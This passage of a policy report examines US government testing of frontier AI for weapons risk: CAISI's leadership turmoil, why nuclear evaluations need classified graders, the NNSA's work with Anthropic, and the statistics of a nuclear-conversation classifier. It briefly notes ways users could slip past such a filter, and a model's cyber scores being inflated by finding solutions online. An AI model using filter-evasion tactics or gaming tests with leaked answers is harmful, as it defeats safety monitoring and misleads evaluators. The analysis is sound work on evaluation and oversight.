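Accounts differ on why Burns was dropped. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also wrote that the White House had stepped in, partly out of hostility to the company. If the press accounts are right, a quarrel with Anthropic, largely over what the Pentagon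 could do with the company's models, determined who would run the body that tests all developers' models.

Chris Fall replaced Burns within days. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall had spent several years at the Office of Naval Research, including a period as acting chief scientist, worked on defence programmes at the White House, and run the Energy Department's Office of Science. That background would be useful for running TRAINS, but it doesn't show that the Navy or the rest of the military controlled the centre. Similarly, Adam Beaumont's years at GCHQ don't show that the intelligence agencies controlled UK AISI.

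Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. A temporary director was an odd choice for a centre whose work was becoming more urgent. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in early November that the centre still didn't have one.

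### The decision on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while Fall was still director, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the company's Fable and Mythos models going offline. Lutnick had signed the letter that began the confrontation, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. Under its mandate, CAISI already worked with the Commerce bureau that administers them, so there was a clear opportunity for test results to shape the decision.

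CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer attributed the outcome to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Politico had named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none came from CAISI or the Pentagon. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

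Much of this rests on press accounts of private discussions, and a test result can influence a decision without reporters hearing about it. Still, it points to a weakness that has little to do with the quality of the tests, which is that no law obliged the government or the developers to act on CAISI's findings. In July CAISI's staff included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had led that work at OpenAI, and Transformer reported that its technical talent was widely considered among the best in Washington.

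### Closer to the White House

The centre's new name, CAISSI, added "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, but the mandate stayed almost the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks from June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The chain of command changed more. In about April, the month Burns arrived and left, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to an unnamed senior Commerce official cited by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Under the October plan, the three senior staff moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official, whose account Reuters relayed, blamed the move on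 coordination problems with Commerce. The two former officials in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a looser, informal arrangement.

The accounts agree on how CAISI was changing but leave its formal status unclear. Raman was still acting director in November, and CAISI was still part of the Commerce Department. None of the anonymous officials explained who would settle a disagreement over a test result.

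The argument for moving the testers closer to the president is that decision-makers would hear them. Cairncross was one of the seven officials on Politico's list, so a tester who reported to him in June would have had a direct route into the discussion, which Fall's office seems to have lacked. Transformer made a similar point about Britain, where Jade Leung both helped lead UK AISI and advised the prime minister on AI, and where the institute appeared to have more influence across government.

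The same connection would let the White House influence the testers. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo, Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Some in the administration thought Trump's June executive order on frontier models gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. So the centre could gain influence over decisions while losing some control over its findings.

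The move could also bring the testers closer to intelligence users. In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. Clayton oversees agencies that use frontier models, including the NSA in its intelligence work. According to press accounts, CAISI's staff report to Kratsios and Cairncross, not Clayton, which keeps the testers somewhat separate from the intelligence agencies. But all three men would work on the same policy for the same president, and a finding that made a useful model look dangerous would be inconvenient for at least one of them.

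### Two figures for one budget

Supporters of the move also hope it will bring more money. Congress provides the centre with $10 million a year, the budget figure in the Associated Press story. Transformer gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

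One account puts UK AISI's budget at eight times the American one and another at almost six times, mainly because only one of them counts the American loan. The British budget is roughly the same in both, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

The president can ask for more money, but Congress decides the regular budget. The loan is a weak substitute because it covers only two years.

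The small budget also affects the centre's independence from military customers. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at no more than about 65 people. With so few staff and such a wide remit, the centre has to get much of its specialist knowledge from outside, and some of the obvious sources are the Pentagon, the NSA and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories.

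## Why does testing for nuclear risk need classified knowledge?

US law keeps most of the detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, so a person without a clearance often can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. A small testing centre can hire chemists and security researchers on the open market, but it will struggle to hire anyone who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has called these risks challenging for a private company to evaluate alone. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, one of its policy staff likewise credited the federal government with "unique expertise". The need for classified knowledge is the main argument for having the NNSA, which maintains the weapons stockpile, also test chatbots.

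### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the basis for a category of secrets called Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it covers "all data" on three subjects, except what the government has declassified:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

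The Act gives the Department of Energy authority over this information across the government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

Most American secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them under a presidential order. By contrast, the law presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. It never becomes public automatically with age. Even a leak doesn't automatically declassify it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*.

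These rules bind companies as well as officials, because they apply to any "person" who generates information that might be Restricted Data, and that includes corporations. A company with authorised staff can get access to such data through a government contract, but it can't keep a classified answer key on its ordinary servers for its researchers to use. The people who know the model best therefore mostly can't mark its answers.

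The law is less clear when a company's model works out something sensitive by itself. The general presumption suggests that the answer is classified from the start. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are related categories), only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. A developer that tested its model thoroughly on nuclear weapons might not know whether its own results were classified, so a cautious company has a reason to leave such tests to the government.

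A developer can also create classified information out of public facts. The Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways to do this. In "association", someone combines a few unclassified facts in a way that produces a classified statement. In "compilation", a large number of similar facts become sensitive because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. Similarly, the routes of all a company's delivery vans might reveal where it keeps its stock, even though one van's route reveals little. Anyone who uses public sources to write a thorough test of a model's nuclear knowledge is selecting and arranging facts, so a better test is more likely to become classified. A language model trained on most of the public literature can also select and arrange facts this way in a single answer.

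Much nuclear knowledge is open, however. Under the rules, basic physics, chemistry and engineering are presumed to be unclassified, as are general descriptions of how nuclear material is made. Detailed weapon designs and "details of the critical steps" in producing the material are presumed to be Restricted Data. The director can't classify new information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs protection. The classified part is therefore mostly the details, which a test for dangerous help most needs to cover.

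### What a grader has to know

A valid test of nuclear risk measures how much a model would help someone make a nuclear weapon. To measure this, a grader has to judge whether each answer is correct, whether it matters for making a weapon, and whether it goes beyond what the person could have found in public sources.

An invented example shows how a test can misjudge which answers are correct. A developer writes 100 questions about an unnamed device and takes the answers from public books. The books are wrong on 20 of the questions, perhaps because each author copied the last, but the developer doesn't know this. Model A has learned the books well and repeats all 20 errors. Model B relies more on its own reasoning and answers 15 of the 20 correctly. Its other five answers are wrong but differ from those in the books.

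| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers on the 80 questions the books get right | 60 | 65 |
| Answers that repeat the books' errors on the other 20 | 20 | 0 |
| True answers on those 20 | 0 | 15 |
| **Score with the public key** | **80** | **65** |
| **Score with the corrected key** | **60** | **80** |

If the developer restricts any model that scores 75 or more, it will restrict A and release B. With the corrected key, it would have done the opposite. Under the public key, a new model that gave correct answers instead of repeating the books' errors would also lose up to 20 points, so the developer could mistake a more dangerous model for a safer one.

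Wrong entries in the key can do only limited damage. Each one can change a model's score by at most one point, so 20 of them can change one model's score by at most 20 points and the gap between two models by at most 40. (In the example, A goes from 15 points ahead to 20 behind, a change of 35.) A developer who knew that the key had 20 errors could still trust it to rank two models that were more than 40 points apart. A cleared reviewer might be able to tell the developer how many errors there are without revealing which entries are wrong. Without such a reviewer, the developer can't tell whether the key has 20 errors or two, and with two the public test would be nearly as good as a secret one.

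Even a perfect answer key wouldn't show which answers matter. Suppose two models each get 80 of the 100 questions right, but only five of the questions concern steps where real weapons programmes get stuck. One model might answer all five correctly and the other none. An uncleared grader would rate the two models equally, because the government keeps the details of those steps secret.

Checking whether an answer goes beyond public sources partly involves searching those sources, which needs no clearance. But if a search finds nothing, the answer could be a real secret or nonsense, and only someone who knows the secret can tell which. A grader with clearance may also have to decide whether public facts are sensitive when combined.

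The grader then has to be careful about what to tell the developer. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, since confirmation can do more damage than the original text. The same worry applies to a chatbot's answers, though they are not quite open literature. A developer that wants to fix its model would like to know which questions it got right, but telling the developer this would reveal the answers to those questions.

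### Other kinds of weapon

The argument is weaker in fields with more open reference knowledge.

| Field | How an uncleared tester can check answers | What may still need secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Open physics and engineering | Weapon details, critical production steps |
| Radiological | Open medical, industrial and safety knowledge | Weaknesses in the security of particular sites |
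| Chemical | Published chemistry, outside experts | Experience from past weapons programmes and defence work |
| Biological | Published biology, harmless laboratory tasks, outside experts | Threat intelligence and some defence research |
| Cyber | Run the attack on a practice system | Real targets, defences and undisclosed flaws |

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use many of these materials, and classification rules treat information solely about health and safety as unclassified by default. A tester would need much less Restricted Data to judge an answer about radiological weapons than one about a nuclear bomb, although developers usually discuss the two together.

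In cyber tests, a computer can often check the answer. A common format is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, from February 2025, reported such tests on a version of ChatGPT that searches the web and writes reports. The model solved 29.6% of the professional-level puzzles, but 17.7% when OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had come across hints or solutions online. The testers could find and correct this flaw without secret information. They had more trouble judging how much the results mattered. OpenAI warned that the puzzles don't represent real cyber operations, in which attackers chain many steps together and evade defences, so experience of real attacks still helps.

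Biologists can test practical skill on harmless work. For example, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from a dataset by FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure that contains a serious mistake and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer options so models had to write their own answers. It gave the same task to 19 scientists with doctorates, whose median score was 42%, while the best model scored 28%. The method and the human comparison are public, so anyone can challenge the choice of questions or the marking.

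Even a test built on unclassified knowledge can be graded badly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the grader for an automated test of whether models could design DNA that evades safety screening might reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. Anthropic planned to retire the test. In the chemistry part of the same assessment, two experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. A classified test for nuclear risk could have the same problems, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

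### What developers have said about the limits

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 card that its tests for nuclear risk used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process". A comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

OpenAI ran two tests with public information. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mainly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge, and the best version of the model got 74% of these right. Jake Hecla, an MIT nuclear security fellow, wrote the questions for both. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but repeated that this judgement was "limited by what we can test". The 74% score is weak evidence for or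 against that conclusion, since a model could miss the other 26% because it lacked crucial knowledge or because it got some minor facts wrong.

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it ran no internal nuclear or radiological evaluations and relied instead on its partnership with the NNSA, a US government agency. Anthropic didn't publish the results, and the NNSA gave it only "high-level metrics and guidance". The same card has many pages on biology, with a description, a threshold and a score for most tests.

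In February 2026 Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that the company gave no reason and suggested that it might now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A single crude bomb would be horrific but might not meet that standard. The September 2026 card has a section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones, though a government could have tested the model for nuclear risk without the card mentioning it.

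### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran something close to an uplift study to find out whether a few capable people could design a nuclear weapon from public information alone. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, where the "Nth country" was whichever country might get the bomb next.

The laboratory used physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in 1964, and Robert Selden joined after Pipkorn left. They worked from unclassified books and papers. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing, and specialists at the laboratory sent back a result. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design on paper that the laboratory's weapons experts judged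 credible.

Livermore's experiment was equivalent to the control group in an uplift study, the group that works without a model. It measured what trained people could do with a library, and a model provides uplift only if people do better with it than they would without it. This baseline was high, but it came from one small team of physicists with doctorates who could ask a weapons laboratory to work out their experimental results. A real outsider would have had less help, and nobody in the experiment had to obtain material or build anything.

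The experiment also supports the argument about graders. The physicists couldn't establish for themselves that their design was sound, so people who knew real weapons had to do it.

Livermore's summary report was secret for decades. In 2003 the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, posted a declassified version online with large parts blacked out. Even a design drawn from public sources, by people chosen because they knew no secrets, was apparently too sensitive to release in full more than 30 years later. The general finding, that a small team could produce such a design, was much less sensitive, so the government could eventually publish it without the design itself.

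### Would a better-informed bomb-maker get any further?

Sceptics doubt that a chatbot's knowledge makes much difference. The basic science of nuclear weapons dates from the 1940s, and much of it is in textbooks. If new graduates could produce a credible design in the 1960s, secrecy about designs can't be what has kept more countries and terrorists from getting the bomb. Sceptics think the real barrier is getting fissile material. OpenAI noted in its 2025 system card that access to this material and the facilities to produce it is "tightly controlled, expensive, and difficult to conceal".

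To use invented numbers, suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough nuclear material for a weapon. If it gets the material, it has a 20% chance of making a working weapon without an AI model and a 60% chance with one. The model triples the overall chance, from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but the risk is still small because the group will almost certainly never get the material. The groups most likely to get it are governments, which can usually hire physicists and have less need for a model.

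The main reply is that producing material also takes knowledge. If the model in the example also doubled the group's chance of getting material, the overall chance would be 12 in 10,000, six times the original figure. The definition of Restricted Data covers producing material as well as designing weapons, so the government evidently thinks some knowledge about production is worth protecting. Such help would matter most to a state with some money and industry but little experience. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction, and judged that its models were still far below it.

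The sceptics are persuasive about small groups, because a better explanation of the physics would not solve the hardest problem those groups face. Their case is weaker for states, since it depends on how much a model can help with production, which Livermore's physicists never had to attempt. An uncleared tester would struggle to settle that question because the details of the critical production steps are secret. So even if the sceptics are right that the risk is low, only someone with classified knowledge could confirm it. Their argument supports spending less on nuclear tests more than it supports relying on public ones.

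### Cleared testers outside the weapons agency

Some judgements about nuclear risk need people with clearances, but those people don't all have to work for the NNSA, the agency that maintains the weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, has to ensure that trained classifiers review Restricted Data from its own work and from the facilities it licenses. It also helps write the classification guides for subjects it shares with the Energy Department. Within the department, the office for environment, health, safety and security, which is separate from the NNSA, makes the final decision to declassify Restricted Data.

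A regulator's staff might know a lot about nuclear fuel but little about warheads, so a civilian tester would probably still have to borrow weapon designers from the NNSA's laboratories. The tester could ask them to grade the model's answers, but still decide what to ask, how to elicit the model's capabilities and how to word the findings.

Anyone who wants to release material that might contain Restricted Data, including an independent tester, must first send it to the Energy Department for review. The department and the Pentagon jointly decide what to declassify from a related category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. As a military customer, the Pentagon can therefore help decide what the public learns about some nuclear findings, whoever ran the test.

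The same rules also recommend putting secrets in a classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible, and they forbid officials from classifying information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment. A tester could try to publish the number of questions, the amount of elicitation and how often the graders disagreed, while keeping the questions and answers in the addendum.

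The overall result is harder to publish, because if an agency reported that a model was good at weapons design, a would-be bomb-maker would know which model to use. The agency could release only the reassuring results, but then readers would infer a bad result when it published nothing about a model. It could avoid this by publishing every result after the same delay, long enough for the developer to add safeguards. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have.

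## How did the US nuclear weapons agency test Claude, and what was made public?

The NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, in a top secret computing environment, to find out whether it would help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither the agency nor Anthropic appears to have published the results. The only published scores from the programme are for a filter they built together in 2025 to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Those scores give some idea of how well the filter worked in a small trial, but they don't show how much Claude knows about making a bomb.

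### The tests

Anthropic and the agency most likely made their agreement in February 2024 and started testing that April, though accounts differ. Anthropic's system cards date the formal partnership to February 2024, while Axios reported that the red-teaming began in April. In an August 2025 post about the filter, Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with the agency "last April". This almost certainly means April 2024, because the same post describes a full year of red-teaming before work on the filter began. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) dates the partnership to August 2025, but that is when the two announced the filter.

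The first model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024, so the tests came too late to affect its release. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. An ordinary Claude account would have been unsuitable because it would have sent the testers' questions, which could contain secrets, to a company's servers.

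The programme began as a pilot, due to run until February 2025, and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in June 2024. The public learned of it in November 2024, seven months after the tests began. By then the government had formalised this kind of testing. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department that summer, the Department of Energy (2024) took the lead on testing AI models for nuclear and radiological threats, both before and after release. It also offered Commerce access to classified cloud systems for testing, for staff with the right clearances and a need to know. In October, President Biden ordered classified nuclear tests of AI models.

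It is much harder to tell what the NNSA tested after the pilot. Anthropic described the partnership in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 and used almost the same words in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Both cards refer to evaluations of "our AI models" without naming any, so readers can't tell whether the NNSA tested Opus 4.6 or, if it did, whether it finished before the release. By contrast, the Opus 4.6 card has separate entries for CAISI's work on that model, one on biology and one on cyber.

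Neither the card Anthropic published in June 2026 nor its September card has a nuclear section. The company's change of safety policy or President Trump's order to federal agencies could explain the omission.

The NNSA gives Anthropic only a summary of its test results. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it shares its complete assessment of weapons risks with its outside testers, including results too sensitive to publish. If those testers include the NNSA, the agency knows more about Anthropic's tests than Anthropic knows about the agency's. But Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decided which safeguards each model needed, and on nuclear risk they had only the agency's summary to go on.

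### How the two sides built the filter

The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It is meant to separate conversations that might be about developing a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

Each side had information that it could not give the other. The NNSA had to protect classified knowledge about weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in four steps:

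1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about making a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
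4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes based on the agency's feedback, and the two repeated the cycle.

A list of what to watch for can be less secret than the knowledge behind it. Suppose a bicycle shop wants its chatbot to recognise thieves. A locksmith could tell the shop to watch for customers who ask how to open a particular lock without its key, and the shop could do this without learning how to open the lock. Such a list still reveals which subjects worry the experts, and Anthropic didn't include the NNSA's list in its public account.

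Checking labels also reveals less than marking a model's answers. An official who labels a question "harmful" confirms that the subject is sensitive without confirming any particular fact about weapons. This avoids much of the difficulty a cleared grader faces in telling a developer which of its model's answers were right.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 made-up prompts, which an Anthropic spokesperson said was for privacy reasons. But people who make up prompts tend to write clear cases. Anthropic acknowledged that its test data contained clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real conversations were "more complex and surprising".

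Repeating the cycle could also have inflated the scores. If a team adjusts a classifier until it does well on a set of prompts, the classifier will score higher on those prompts than on new ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes Anthropic using the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic called its results preliminary and didn't say whether it had kept some prompts back for a final test.

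### What the scores mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

It didn't say how many of the prompts were harmless, but the three figures are enough to work this out. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These mistakes made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73) and 27% were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless.

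Eighty harmless prompts is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no false alarms. The answer is about 3/n, known as the rule of three, which gives 3.75% for 80 prompts. The trial is therefore good evidence against a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it can't rule out a rate of 3%.

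Even a 3% false-positive rate would produce a lot of false alarms if nearly all conversations are harmless. In an invented example of a million conversations about nuclear subjects, 100 are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of those if it did as well as in the trial. The number of false alarms depends on the true false-positive rate, and every rate in this table is consistent with the trial.

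| True false-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 95 | about 37,500 | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about half |
| 0% | 95 | 0 | all |

In the top row, a reviewer would have to read about 400 flagged conversations to find one that mattered, compared with two in the third row. The top row is close to the worst case that fits the data, so the real false-alarm rate may well be much lower. But Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below 0.01%.

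The overall accuracy of 96.2%, which news reports rounded to 96%, is the least useful of the three figures. In the invented example, a classifier that never flagged anything would still get 999,900 of the million conversations right, an accuracy of 99.99%, but would miss every conversation it was meant to flag.

The detection rate is based on more prompts, about 220 harmful ones, so the true rate for similar prompts is probably between 91% and 97%. The main doubt is whether real attempts resemble the test prompts. Someone who suspects that a filter is in use can split a question into innocent-looking parts or present it as coursework. The filter may also consistently miss certain styles of asking, in which case someone who got past it once would probably get past it again by asking the same way.

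By August 2025, Anthropic had some evidence from real use. The classifier had flagged test conversations by Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is encouraging because the red team hadn't written its prompts to test the classifier, though it had made them concerning on purpose. Anthropic didn't mention catching any real user who was trying to make a weapon.

The classifier also raised false alarms in real use, so the true false-alarm rate isn't zero. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context helped it correctly identify them as harmless. A second check like this can make a high false-alarm rate manageable. If it cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms, the 37,500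 in the top row would shrink to 375. Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the second tool cleared, or whether it also cleared any harmful conversations.

In August 2025 the classifier was experimental and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic, so it could not have caught harmful conversations in the rest. It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses it. The June 2026 system card's section on new safeguards describes classifiers for several other subjects, including biology, chemistry and cyber security, but not the nuclear one. Since the nuclear classifier was no longer new, its omission doesn't show that Anthropic stopped using it.

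### What is public and what is not

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | That they took place, when they began, the names of the first two models | The tasks, how hard the testers pushed the model, which later models they tested |
| The results | That the NNSA sends Anthropic high-level metrics and guidance | Claude's scores, any threshold for concern |
| Release decisions | That the results inform safety measures | Whether the NNSA ever advised against a release or asked for a delay |
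| How the classifier works | The steps for building and checking it | The risk indicators, the full set of prompts |
| How well it works | Its scores on the synthetic prompts | The share of traffic it covers, its false-alarm rate in real use |

Anthropic was much more open about its biology tests than its nuclear ones. For the Claude 4 system card, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold increase would create significant additional risk and that anything up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. It considered the result close enough to the limit that it released Opus 4 with stronger protections. Critics can use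 these details to argue that the groups were too small or the limits too generous, but nobody outside the programme can assess the nuclear tests this way because no score or limit has been published.

The classifier's existence doesn't show that the NNSA found anything alarming in Claude's answers. A filter for suspicious questions would be a sensible precaution even if those answers were useless, since later models would probably give better ones. Claude's continued sale doesn't prove that the model passed either, because there may not have been a pass mark.

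Some of what the two sides learned may have reached other companies. In 2024 Anthropic planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. In 2025 it planned to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum now has a programme to develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. This could help other developers protect their models, but they would still need the NNSA, or someone with similar knowledge, to check their labels.

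### The NNSA as a user of AI

The NNSA, which tests models for nuclear risk, also uses AI in its own weapons work. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page on national security, AI is speeding up the simulations that the agency uses to maintain the stockpile. The agency is also exploring AI for every stage of a weapon's life, from discovering materials to optimising designs and manufacturing, and hopes to "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system".

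The department doesn't name any companies on the page, and much of this work probably doesn't involve chatbots. For example, the page mentions "surrogate models", which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations and are usually specialised programs. So the page shows that the NNSA wants AI for designing weapons, but not that it wants Claude for this.

The evidence of frontier models at the weapons laboratories is better. In describing its plans for a wider partnership with the Energy Department, Anthropic listed two past projects, the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that once ran the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore's scientists could use Claude to process complex data and generate hypotheses in areas such as energy, climate science and nuclear deterrence, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment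 at Lawrence Livermore*, a summary of a Nextgov report. "Nuclear deterrence" could cover anything from warhead physics to studies of how other countries might react to a crisis, so this doesn't establish that anyone used Claude to design a weapon.

OpenAI also works with the laboratories both to assess risks and to supply them with models. It first worked with Los Alamos, another of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. In early 2025 it announced a broader partnership to supply its models to the national laboratories. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* reported that OpenAI said the partnership built on the earlier risk work and expected it to lead to more joint safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One focus was the laboratories' work on reducing the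 risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to review each nuclear use carefully and have researchers with security clearances advise on it. These accounts describe work on securing nuclear weapons, and none shows OpenAI's models being used to design them.

It isn't clear how far the NNSA separates its testers from its users. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the tests in 2024, was in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, which means stopping terrorists and other countries from getting nuclear weapons. People in that role have good reason to take a dangerous result seriously. Smith's role suggests that the tests belonged to a different part of the agency from the stockpile work, but one official's job title is weak evidence. Testers and users may be less separate at the laboratories. Anthropic thanked staff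 at the Energy Department's laboratories for helping to build the classifier, but didn't say which ones. If Livermore was one of them, the same institution helped make Claude safer and used it for research related to nuclear weapons.

Testing Claude in a top secret environment also made it easier to use Claude in one. Someone had to prepare the model for a classified system before the NNSA could test it, and other agencies could benefit from that experience. In November 2024, a week before the tests became public, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios later described the NNSA partnership as an effort to find ways to "safely deploy Claude in top secret environments", which sounds more like preparing a product for a customer than checking it for danger. Anthropic has consistently described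 the purpose as assessing the risk that its models could help spread nuclear weapons, and the work could easily have served both purposes.

In March 2026, after Trump's order against Anthropic, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That description is broad enough to cover both the testing programme and the Livermore scientists' use of Claude.

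## What happened to testing when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic?

The Energy Department's review was one result of a dispute over a military contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The order applied to the agencies that test Claude as well as those that buy it. CAISI seems to have kept testing Anthropic's models anyway. There is no public evidence on whether the NNSA did.

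### The two disputed uses

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

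Anthropic prohibited the use of its models in autonomous weapons because, it said, AI was not yet reliable enough, and in domestic surveillance because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. Only the first objection could lapse as models improve. Scientific American reported that Amodei was willing to support national defence except in ways that would make America "more like our autocratic adversaries".

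An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in mid-February that neither prohibition related to the military's current operations (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide on future uses. Late in the dispute, the Pentagon offered new contract wording, but Anthropic said it contained "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will, according to PBS.

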